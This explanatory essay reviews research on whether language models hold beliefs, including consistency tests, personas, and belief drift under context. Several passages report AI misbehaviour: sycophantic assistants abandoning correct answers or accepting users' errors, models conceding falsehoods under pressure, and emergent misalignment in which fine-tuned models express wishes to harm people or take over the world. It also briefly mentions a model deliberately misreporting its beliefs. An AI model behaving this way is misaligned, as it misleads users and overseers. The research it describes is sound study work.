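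Smolin and Wilder's results improved with a model's general capability, which depends on much more than its size. In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's beliefs stayed consistent as a conversation grew longer. They used multiple-choice questions on which any option counted as correct, so that a model couldn't appear inconsistent just because it was bad at the task.

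Larger size alone didn't make the models more consistent, but further pretraining on code and mathematics did. This is plausible, since a program or a proof has to use each definition consistently. However, the models with this extra training also made more logical errors. Tsujimura and colleagues concluded that consistent beliefs and superficially consistent answers don't necessarily go together.

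*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) cites evidence that larger models break other rules of logic and probability less often, as Zhu and Griffiths found. "Consistency" covers several abilities, and a model that improves at one may not improve at the others.

### Is a useful summary a belief?

The failures at the start of this section are weak evidence against belief, because people also misjudge combined probabilities and respond to wording. *LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian* found that models often did better on tasks by revising their probabilities with a learned shortcut than they would have by following the rules of probability exactly. The paper interprets this as a sign that the models' assumptions about the world were wrong, in which case reasoning from them perfectly would preserve the error.

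Wilder acknowledges in an essay that a system can be perfectly predictable without believing anything, and argues that to have beliefs it must also behave in a way that makes sense by some standard of rationality. But a medical risk calculator that recommended screening above a threshold would fit Smolin and Wilder's formula very well, and it raises the same problem as the chess program. Shevlin's reply about breadth applies here too, because the same formula predicted the strongest models' choices about patients, werewolves and experiments.

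The tasks were also narrow. Each had only two possible outcomes, so one number could represent everything the model needed to believe about them. All 16 questions about a case concerned the same unknown, and every prompt repeated the case details and asked for reasoning first, so a model could make a fresh estimate each time without keeping a belief from one question to the next. This differs from a travel assistant that relies on a stored fact about Canberra. Smolin and Wilder leave tasks with more than one decision to future work.

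The results give an interpretationist good reason to say that the strongest models have degrees of belief in these settings. They also count against the strong imitation claim, because equivalent wordings made little difference to the strongest models' choices. A representationalist would still want to find z in the activations and change it, to see whether all 16 answers changed together. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their findings and still deny that the models believe anything. Yamin and colleagues similarly caution that a sufficiently sophisticated model could pass their test while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

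## Do a model's beliefs hold under argument and changing context?

Nobody argued with the models in Smolin and Wilder's experiments, but users often do. Suppose a user tells the travel assistant that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and the assistant apologises and books a flight there. It may have treated the user's statement as evidence, which is reasonable if the user is usually right. Or it may have given way to pressure, in which case it would have done the same for a user who knew nothing about Australia. Of these, only giving way to pressure counts against belief, since beliefs are supposed to respond to evidence.

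### How much an objection should count

If we know how often an adviser is right, we can calculate how far the advice should move a belief. Suppose a question has two possible answers. A model is 80% sure of one, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time chooses the other. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the model's answer is right should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63.

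The model should become less sure but keep its answer. If the adviser had agreed, the probability should have risen to 0.90. In general, the model should switch only when its confidence is below the adviser's accuracy.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, gave Google's Gemma 3 12B questions of this kind about the latitudes of cities. They then told Gemma what another model had answered and how accurate that model was. The other model was fictional, so the researchers could choose both. In half the conditions, they also hid Gemma's first answer from it.

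When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence on average 2.58 times as far as it should have, compared with only about 1.1 times for supporting advice. In the example above, a fall 2.58 times as large would lower the model's confidence from 80% to 37% and reverse its answer. The table compares the confidence below which a model should switch answers with the confidence below which Gemma did so more than half the time.

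| Adviser's accuracy | Should switch below | Gemma usually switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser who is right half the time on a question with two answers provides no information. Gemma often changed its answer when such an adviser disagreed, although it would have made some of these switches without any advice.

Gemma changed its answer after 39.2% of objections when it could see its first answer, compared with 85.0% when that answer was hidden. In an easier test, which asked which of two numbers was even, the researchers sometimes replaced Gemma's answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time but its own correct answer only 8.8% of the time, so it wasn't just copying the answer it saw.

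The model's responses did partly follow the evidence, since it switched more often when the adviser was more accurate and less often when its own confidence was higher. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* counts a model as inconsistent if it defers more often on answers it is more confident in, however often it defers overall. The form of the evidence may matter too, because *LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian* found that some ways of presenting evidence led models to change their probabilities in a nearly ideal way.

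### Where sycophancy comes from

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it should correct them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five assistants tested. In one example, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest producer of rice in 2020. When the user doubted this and asked if it was sure, GPT-4 apologised and changed its answer to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions. When a user attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often accepted the error, even though they could name the right poet when asked.

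Sharma and colleagues suspected that human ratings were partly responsible, since developers had used them to train all five assistants. They analysed 15,000 pairs of responses that people had compared and found that matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which response people preferred. People also tended to prefer truthful responses, but training on such comparisons can reward a model for agreeing with users who have given it no reason to agree.

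More recent evidence suggests that ratings are a weaker source of sycophancy than this. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy. In three sets of human comparisons, people preferred the more agreeable response more often, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models, favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points. In a dataset with raters from five countries, the raters favoured the less agreeable response by 2.3 points.

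Training with automated judges can also make a model more agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model using judges whose grading instructions either emphasised or played down values such as supportiveness and empathy. Emphasising these values raised inappropriate agreement by 2.95 points, although the researchers chose the values because they were likely to have this effect. Without any training, putting a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points across 14 models.

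Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, studied what happens inside three small models when they give in to a user. They used questions that a model answered correctly until the user stated a wrong opinion. In Llama 3.1 8B, from around layer 12, the opinion influenced the position where the answer would begin, and the answer itself emerged from layer 17 onwards. A small set of attention heads carried the opinion. Switching them off removed most of the sycophancy and barely affected accuracy on questions without an opinion. Asking only "Are you sure?" worked through different heads, which suppressed the original answer.

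The correct answer therefore remains available in the network. But in Chen and colleagues' experiments, the attention heads that normally retrieve the right answer retrieved the user's answer instead, so the model probably doesn't retrieve "Canberra" and then switch to "Sydney" to agree with the user.

### Five claims that should be hard to give up

Changing an answer about rice production may not mean much, because people also change their minds easily about such things. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested claims that people rarely give up. They define core beliefs as those that many other beliefs depend on, and they expect a believer to hold on to them even when unable to answer every argument against them. They tried to make models accept five falsehoods: that the Earth is flat, that the Apollo Moon landing was fake, that Barcelona is the capital of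 Spain, that evolution is false, and that 2 + 2 = 5.

The researchers pressured the model over many turns by appealing to its trust in the user, raising general doubts about whether a language model can know anything, and using its earlier concessions against it. They gave no specific evidence for any of the false claims.

All eight models in the first group, released by October 2025, gave way, typically within three to eight turns. The researchers tested eight successors in February 2026, and some were much more resistant. According to an early supplement by Sokol and colleagues, GPT-5-mini gave way on all five claims and GPT-5.2 on none, over 65 turns in total. GPT-5.2 offered to reason from the premise that the Earth is flat but refused to affirm it as fact. Gemini 3 Pro agreed that evolution was false, then took this back when the pressure continued.

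The supplement to *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* reports that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted on all five claims, but the current main text, from October 2026, supersedes that result and reports that every model eventually gave way. The newer models were harder to move. The techniques that had worked on the older models failed on some of them, so Sokol and colleagues used further arguments about the models' right to be certain and their way of arguing. The abstract of an earlier version had also reported that the newer models failed under pressure.

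Sokol and colleagues count a model as giving way on a claim if it endorses the falsehood or suspends judgement in at least one of five conversations. A model that did so in one conversation in ten would have a 41% chance of failing this test on any given claim, if the conversations were independent. They don't report how often each outcome occurred, so we can't tell from their results whether a model gives way rarely or every time.

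### When a friendly model gives way

The supplement also describes a test in which the researchers gave GPT-5.2 a "friendly" personality before arguing with it about the Moon landing. After extended pressure, it withdrew its claim that the landing happened and said it had no justified degree of belief either way. It gave 50% as the number to use if it had to choose one.

Sokol and colleagues took this as strong evidence that GPT-5.2's usual resistance didn't come from a stable view of the world. They thought its developers had probably trained it to keep defending well-established claims, and that the instruction to be friendly had undone this training. They argued that people with genuine core beliefs usually keep them when the social setting changes.

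But people also yield according to their social role. A guest may not challenge a host who says the Moon landing was faked, and a junior employee may agree with a manager's mistake, without either changing their mind. The October text acknowledges that people may accommodate someone without abandoning a belief, and that the researchers didn't test any people. It also allows that post-training could produce a commitment as central as one produced by pretraining. After all, most people learned from a parent or teacher that the Earth is round, and we still say they believe it.

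The friendly personality may not have been the deciding factor either. GPT-5.2 accepted the argument that it can't verify its own reasoning without relying on that reasoning. The main text describes similar arguments succeeding against newer models without that personality. The supplement reports the personality test for only one model and one claim.

Sokol and colleagues have better evidence in how the models came to withdraw their claims. Someone who can't refute a Moon-landing sceptic can admit this and still believe the landing happened. The models instead defended a claim while they had a rebuttal and withdrew it when they ran out. This is a good reason to doubt that these were core beliefs, but a weaker reason to doubt that the models had ordinary beliefs, which people often revise when they lose an argument.

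To find out whether a model had really stopped believing that the Moon landing happened, researchers would need evidence from outside the argument. They could give the model an unrelated task that depends on the landing having happened or, as the main text suggests, check whether its internal representation of the claim changed when it conceded.

### How many other claims a belief survives

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measure stability without arguing with the model. They propose that two beliefs can be equally strong on their own but differ in how well they fit with everything else the model considers possible. A model might give the same probability to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but its belief about Oslo would be more fragile if it also found "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible.

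They define the graded stability of a belief P as

γ(P) = (number of other claims x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of other claims x).

The other claims are all those the model doesn't reject, including any it is undecided about. Pr(P | x) is the probability of P given that x is true, and t is the lowest probability that counts as belief.

In an invented example, a model gives "Oslo is in Norway" a probability of 0.70, the threshold t is 0.60, and there are ten other claims that the model doesn't reject.

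| Claim supposed to be true | Probability that Oslo is in Norway | Does the belief survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Seven claims about other countries, such as "Lima is in Peru" | 0.70 for each | Yes, all seven times |
| "Bergen is in Norway" | 0.72 | Yes |
| "Shops in Oslo take Swedish kronor" | 0.40 | No |
| "Oslo is in Sweden" | 0.02 | No |

The belief holds under eight of the ten claims, so its stability is 0.8. If "Paris is in France" also had a probability of 0.70 and none of the ten claims affected it, its stability would be 1.

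Dies and colleagues applied this measure to 12 models with 3 to 72 billion weights. They got the probabilities by applying Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's three-way truth probe to single statements and to sentences of the form "Given x, P". Average stability was typically 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.71 for the uses of medicines and 0.74 for the meanings of words. Larger models weren't consistently more stable.

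A belief's probability alone explained less than half of the variation in its stability. The same claims also tended to be unusually stable or fragile across different models, which suggests that the measure reflects more than random error.

To see whether stability predicts behaviour, the researchers paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability. They asked the model whether each statement was true, then questioned its answer three times without giving a reason. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, the less stable beliefs moved more on average. The differences were small, with medians of 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points per challenge depending on the subject. In 24 combinations, the 95% confidence interval included zero. The measure counted movement in either direction, so a model that became more confident when challenged would count as having moved.

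The Oslo example may be misleading about the scores, because nearly all the other claims about cities in the real test concern a different city, and supposing that Lima is in Peru shouldn't change where Oslo is. Average stability was 0.88, so about one claim in eight still pushed a belief below the threshold. Many of these failures probably came from irrelevant text disturbing the model or the probe rather than from conflicts between beliefs. Dies and colleagues caution that the exact scores depend on how they estimate the probabilities, and that a false belief can be very stable.

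### Reading 80,000 words of politics

A model's answers can also change when nobody challenges them. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions about their views before and after an activity. In the reading task, the models answered 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control and abortion, read conservative or progressive texts of up to 80,000 words, and then answered again. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers.

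The researchers only put the conservative texts in Grok 4's prompt and didn't change its weights, although *The malleable mind* (2026), AIhub's summary of the study, opens by describing the model as trained on them.

The other activities were web research on political subjects, a debate with another model, and a conversation in which another model tried to persuade the first. The debates and persuasion conversations used different questions, about moral dilemmas and whether to help with potentially unsafe requests. The table shows the percentage of stated views that changed.

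| Model | Reading | Web research | Debate | Persuasion with information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 1.7% | 54.7% | 72.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4% | 10.6% | 24.9% | 27.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.2% | 10.1% | 44.4% | 37.8% |
| Grok 4 | 27.2% | 10.8% | not tested | not tested |

The high figures for GPT-5 don't necessarily mean that it gave in to pressure. Moral dilemmas have good arguments on both sides, and a model that agrees to help with a request after discussion may have changed what it is willing to do without changing any belief about the world.

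The models' actions changed too. Geng and colleagues gave them tasks where their choice of action implied a view, such as choosing a vegan restaurant, which might imply support for veganism. After reading, Grok 4 changed 23.3% of its choices, close to the figure for its stated views. But after debates, Claude Sonnet 4 changed 40.0% of its actions and only 24.9% of its stated views. In longer persuasive conversations, stated views mostly changed in the early rounds, but actions kept changing.

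Stated views generally moved towards the politics of the texts, but the net movement could be much smaller than the share of answers that changed. GPT-5 initially gave conservative answers to 21.6% of the survey questions. This share rose by 7.2 points after it read conservative texts and fell by 1.4 points after it read progressive ones. Since 13.5% of its answers changed overall, many must have moved against the text.

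Geng and colleagues also tested whether the models were responding to arguments about the survey topics. For a smaller set of texts and questions, they blanked out up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each topic. This didn't consistently reduce the shift. They concluded that the overall framing of the texts mattered more than specific information about the topics.

We would expect that result if the model were simply continuing in the spirit of a conservative book. But a person who read *The Conservative Mind*, one of the texts, and was persuaded of some general principles might also change their view on gun control without reading anything about guns. Researchers could try to separate these explanations by using books with the same style and vocabulary that argue for the opposite principles.

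## If there are beliefs, are they the model's or the character's?

A model may give more conservative answers after reading conservative books because it has started to speak as their authors would. In that case, its new views belong to a character and not necessarily to the network.

This view goes back to 2022. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, the computer scientist Jacob Andreas argued that a model learns to represent the beliefs and goals of the people whose text it predicts. A writer known as janus called base models "simulators" in an essay of that name. On this view, a base model can simulate many characters, such as a knowledgeable doctor or a Shakespearean villain, and the text so far determines which one. In 2023, Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed in *Nature* that people should describe what chatbots do as role-play and be slow to attribute human mental states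 to them.

### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) turned these ideas into a theory of AI assistants. Their main claims are that a model learns in pretraining to simulate many personas, based on real people, fictional characters and AI systems, and that post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished system behaves.

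In an example from Marks and colleagues, a base model completes a story about Linda, who asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story well, the model has to keep track of what David knows and Linda doesn't. The researchers are wary of attributing beliefs to the network, but they think it makes sense to attribute them to the Assistant, just as readers attribute beliefs to David and Linda.

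Their best evidence comes from surprising effects of training. In emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. For example, after researchers trained models to answer simple programming requests with insecure code, the models also expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. Writing insecure code and expressing these desires have little in common, except that both suit a malicious character.

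On a strict version of the theory, each training example is evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is, and training roughly follows Bayes' theorem. In the table's invented example, each new probability is the old one multiplied by the chance that such a character would write insecure code without being asked, with the results then rescaled to add up to 100%.

| Kind of assistant | Before training | Chance of writing insecure code | After one example | After two |
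|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and honest | 98% | 1% | 55% | 3% |
| Careless | 1% | 30% | 17% | 26% |
| Malicious | 1% | 50% | 28% | 71% |

Even an honest assistant would probably write insecure code if the user asked for it, so such an example would be weak evidence about the assistant's character. Consistent with this, when researchers kept the same code but changed the training prompts to request it, the models no longer became broadly misaligned.

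A new character can also bring new factual claims. After researchers trained one model to use archaic bird names, it also gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the 1880s. Researchers trained another model on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

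Marks and colleagues explain results that researchers already knew, and it is easier to find a character that fits a known result than to predict a new one, so evidence from activations is useful. Miles Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that strongly controls emergent misalignment. The same feature is active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, so the training that produced the misalignment seems to have made the model draw on a type of character it had already learned.

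Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) identifies directions for character traits by comparing a model's activations when it shows a trait with its activations when it doesn't. Other researchers had found truth directions in much the same way. Adding the direction for "evil" made two small models talk about unethical acts. Adding the direction for "hallucination" made them invent information, so how often a model makes things up can depend partly on something like a character trait.

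Marks and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability methods may be better at finding features left over from pretraining than new ones, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is. They also discuss behaviour that doesn't fit any human character. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, its reasoning confirmed the sum, but its answer first called the sum incorrect, then correct, and apologised for the confusion.

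Their best guess is that the network was trying to combine an expectation that the Assistant is knowledgeable with an expectation that it says no to very simple arithmetic questions, perhaps because they look like tricks. They compare it to an actor who has received contradictory stage directions. But the model may just have learned to start such answers with "No", a habit that has nothing to do with character. Their theory is also hard to refute, because it can explain any inhuman answer as a human character played badly.

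*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* reports a more direct test. Researchers trained Qwen3-32B on documents stating that "Qwen3" believes a certain false claim. A network that only predicts what its character would do should then act as if the claim were true. The model did so to a moderate extent when the false belief was harmless, but much less when it could harm the user. Describing Qwen3's beliefs only in the prompt had no such effect. The theory therefore seems to describe part of what this model does.

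### An alien behind a mask, or no one at all

If the Assistant is a character, the model behind it may or may not have beliefs of its own. The model could be like an actor playing Hamlet, who has beliefs that Hamlet lacks, or like a computer simulating the weather, which has no beliefs about the weather. Dung and Thormann (2026) point out that researchers use "roleplay" in many different and possibly contradictory ways.

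Marks and colleagues contrast two extreme pictures. In one, the network is a shoggoth, an alien creature from horror fiction, and the Assistant is a mask it wears for its own reasons. The creature could believe things that the Assistant sincerely denies, and it could one day take off the mask. In the other, the network is like an operating system that runs a simulation, and the Assistant is a person in that simulation. The network has no more aims of its own than the laws of physics do, so if anything has beliefs, the characters do.

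Some behaviour fits the second picture better. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that marks a chat. It produced the rest of a data file in which such a sentence might appear, rather than a poem. If the network had stable aims of its own, they would presumably also show in the text it produces outside chats, but that text usually resembles a base model's.

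There are exceptions. In one experiment, a user announces a coin flip. If it lands heads, Claude has to solve a problem about dice, and if it lands tails, Claude has to help poison a city's water supply. The text breaks off just before the user reports the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's sentence with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, while its base model typically gave the two about equal probabilities in experiments of this type. Post-training had biased the model's predictions toward the outcome the Assistant would prefer. This could mean that the network has preferences of its own, or that the Assistant's traits affect whatever the network writes. Marks and colleagues don't think the evidence settles which.

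An intermediate possibility is that a model switches between characters who know different things, which makes it especially hard to say what the model believes. Suppose that a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever someone mentions those Olympics. In the second case, Bob's "I don't know" would be honest, even though the network contains the answer.

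### Playing Darwin and believing him

A character from the past is a good test because many people once sincerely believed things that a modern model represents as false. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) gave models 15 personas: ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five typical people of particular periods. For each persona, they wrote 120 false statements that the persona would probably have believed. One of Darwin's was that light waves travel through a "luminiferous aether". They also wrote 120 false statements on similar topics that the persona would have rejected.

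They tried several ways of creating each persona:

- They described the character in a system prompt, or put up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life before the conversation.
- They fine-tuned the model on 300 examples of the character answering questions.
- They used a deeper method called Open Character Training. They wrote a short account of the character's voice and outlook, trained the model to prefer answers that fit it, and then trained it on self-descriptions written as the character.

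For comparison, they trained models on bad medical advice to produce emergent misalignment.

Sturgeon and colleagues then applied truth probes to the statements. They set the scale so that 0 was the average score for false statements and 1 the average for true ones, and retrained the probe for each fine-tuned model in case fine-tuning had changed how the model represented truth. They also adapted two of the tests other researchers had used on implanted facts. In the first, they started the model's reply with a false claim and then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the second, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

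| Training | Rise in probe score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character examples | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rows aren't fully comparable. The first two concern beliefs from the persona's era. For emergent misalignment, the rise of 0.28 comes from statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse people who committed them, while the other two figures cover 390 statements in 13 categories. Elsewhere, the paper also gives 0.12 as the gap between era beliefs and other falsehoods at one layer. At a later layer, that gap was 0.20. Training on in-character examples produced no such gap.

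The model trained on in-character examples took on the character's identity in 98% of its answers to questions about who it was. But it defended only 14% of the character's false beliefs, compared with 65% of statements that were true both then and now. Someone who believed in the aether as firmly as in an ordinary fact would have no reason to give it up more easily. The model often withdrew the claim while still speaking as the character, so it hadn't simply dropped the role. Its modern knowledge seems to have affected which of the character's beliefs it would defend.

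The role still had some influence. The model defended only 0.5% of the false claims the character would have rejected. The era's false beliefs also scored 0.43 on the probe, well above the average for falsehoods, but they had scored almost as high before the training, perhaps because they sound plausible.

Open Character Training came closer to producing real belief. The trained model defended old errors and also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. Sturgeon and colleagues think it partly moved from playing a role to adopting a worldview. The effect on the probes was clearest in the larger of the two models they trained this way.

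The Llama model with emergent misalignment gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions only 6% of the time, yet its truth representation changed more. It also defended false claims more often than true ones, by 56% to 35%, so it wasn't just refusing to back down. To rule out the amount of training as the cause, the researchers trained characters with the same method and number of examples, and emergent misalignment still had the larger effect. They suggest that role-play retrieves a character the model already contains, whereas emergent misalignment changes part of its worldview. On the persona selection model, a malicious character would instead have replaced the helpful one. A rise in the probe score is compatible with both accounts.

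Probe scores matched the model's behaviour only loosely. The model defended about 7% of claims whose probe score was one standard deviation below average and 27% of those one standard deviation above. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may track how likely or coherent a statement is, and they use "belief" as shorthand for the combined results.

Role-play can affect probe readings more in a long conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes giving a Gemma model the transcript of a conversation in which an AI explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. For questions related to the conversation, the probe's readings reversed, so it marked factual answers as false. Its readings for general questions stayed roughly the same. Gemma hadn't written the conversation, and a probe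 may detect what is true within a story as well as what the model would maintain outside it, as the earlier experiments with prompted falsehoods suggested.

### Is the world good, safe and alive?

Darwin's beliefs about the aether are easy to separate from the Assistant's, but every character a model plays might share some opinions. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) looked for these by giving eight models two surveys designed for people. The first has 18 questions about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive, where "alive" means it has intentions and isn't just a machine. The second has 42 questions on subjects such as human nature, free will and the source of morality.

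The models rated the world lower than people did on all four scales of the first survey, and rewording its questions barely changed the scores. In the second survey, two runs of the same model gave different answers to 13% of the questions on average, compared with 22% for runs of two different models. So the answers were fairly stable, and the differences between models weren't just noise.

Post-training may have caused the gloomier outlook. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored within the human range for good, safe and alive, while the post-trained version scored significantly lower on all three. The paper's summary refers to base models in general, but this comparison involves only one pair of models. Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that a model trained to anticipate harm may come to represent the world as less safe. Another possibility is that post-training changed who was answering.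 A base model continues the survey as some human writer might, while the Assistant may be a character who doesn't say that the universe has intentions.

The researchers also began some conversations with a sentence telling the model it was an AI agent, a philosopher, a tax accountant, or a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes. The first two identities had no effect on the models' ratings of the world, and the two tax identities had only small effects. Answers to the second survey changed more, especially when the model was told it helped clients evade taxes. The philosopher identity moved answers towards the view that reality is spiritual, and the accountant identity moved them towards respect for hierarchy.

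Lopez-Sola and colleagues conclude that ratings of the world behave more like stable dispositions, and that a persona draws on only part of a wider worldview. But a single sentence is a weak way to create a persona, and an accountant has no obvious reason to find the world less enticing than a philosopher does. The ratings also weren't fixed, since a model's scores rose on all four scales after two copies of it had talked freely for 60 messages. The surveys record only the models' answers, and the researchers suggest looking for matching patterns in the activations.

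### The weights, the conversation or the persona

Suppose the travel assistant has a belief about Canberra. Millions of people may be using the same model at once, so there could be one believer or millions. *The Artificial Self* argues that we can coherently draw the boundary of an AI's identity in many ways, such as around the model, one running instance or a persona.

The model, as defined by its weights, is an obvious candidate for what holds the beliefs, since the weights store the fact about Canberra. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) recounts that Chalmers rejects this candidate because a model in this sense is an abstract mathematical function, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves so differently in different contexts that no coherent set of beliefs fits it. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because a data centre in New York may process one message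 in a conversation and a data centre in Texas the next, while a single chip can handle many conversations at once.

That leaves the model as it runs in one conversation, wherever the computing happens. But some services switch models partway through, for example from a fast one to one that reasons at length. Chalmers therefore identifies the believer with the thread of the conversation, which can continue from one model to another. Beckmann and Butlin disagree, because the second model receives only the text and has to compute its own activations from it.

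Beckmann and Butlin illustrate this with a finding about rhymes. When Claude was asked to follow the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it activated a feature for "rabbit" before it began the next line, which ended in that word. If another model had taken over after the line's opening words, "His hunger", it would have received the text but not the plan, and might have ended the line with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin therefore think that a conversation that switches models partway through contains two minds in succession.

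The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that even one model provides enough continuity for a lasting believer, because he thinks only the transcript and the unchanged weights connect one step to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention carries much more from step to step than the transcript does. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction after 101 tokens can draw on 64,000 separate channels from earlier tokens (eight per layer, across 80 layers and 100 earlier positions). Some of these channels carry plans, or facts about the person under discussion.

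Beckmann and Butlin also propose personas as candidates. Chalmers reports that people write to him about a conscious being they believe has emerged in their chats, and he calls this character Aura. Christina Lu and colleagues reproduced something similar by gradually steering a conversation with Qwen 3 32B towards the model's own experience. The model's activations moved away from a region typical of the Assistant, and when the researchers limited this movement, the Aura-like behaviour disappeared.

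In a small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin edited the activations that Qwen had stored from its earlier replies as Aura, changing them by about 15% in the direction of the Assistant but leaving the text of the conversation the same. They asked "who are you?" ten times. The model always called itself a ghost in the machine without the edit and a language model with it. It was therefore partly relying on its earlier activations to stay in character.

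If personas are the believers, a new believer might begin whenever the character changes. The friendly GPT-5.2 that stopped defending the Moon landing could then be a different believer from the usual one, but only if friendliness changes the model's character that deeply. A new persona would start with access to everything its predecessor had learned in the conversation. Alternatively, Aura might be the same believer in every conversation. Two users could then tell Aura contradictory things, and it would believe both. Each branch of Aura has had different experiences, so Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person who holds different beliefs at different times.

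The second version also requires personas to have natural boundaries; otherwise nobody could tell when Aura had returned. Beckmann and Butlin find partial evidence for three distinct personas: the Assistant, Aura and the "evil" character of emergent misalignment. They describe their own experiments as preliminary.

Each candidate leads us to expect different experimental results.

| Who believes | Evidence that would favour it | Main difficulty |
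|---|---|---|
| The model | Its representation of what is true stays the same whichever character is speaking, and guides what it does | It behaves very differently in different conversations |
| The model in one conversation | A new character in the same conversation keeps using what the previous one learned and planned | Its values can change completely partway through |
| The persona | Representations of truth change with the character, and change back when that character returns in another conversation | Separate conversations share no memories |

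The probe readings hardly changed during the shallow role-play of Darwin, which supports attributing the beliefs to the model. The reversed readings in the chakra conversation suggest instead that they belong to the persona, and Beckmann and Butlin cite a similar result about preferences. A direction that tracks how much the Assistant likes a task is strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for phishing emails, but becomes strongly active for phishing when the evil persona is speaking.

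Researchers could test all three candidates on the travel assistant. They could convince it that Australia's capital has moved to Melbourne, switch it to another persona and ask for a flight to the capital. If the new persona books a flight to Melbourne and the activations represent the move as real, the belief has persisted after the change of character. If it books a flight to Canberra even though the news is still in the conversation, the belief may have belonged to the Assistant.
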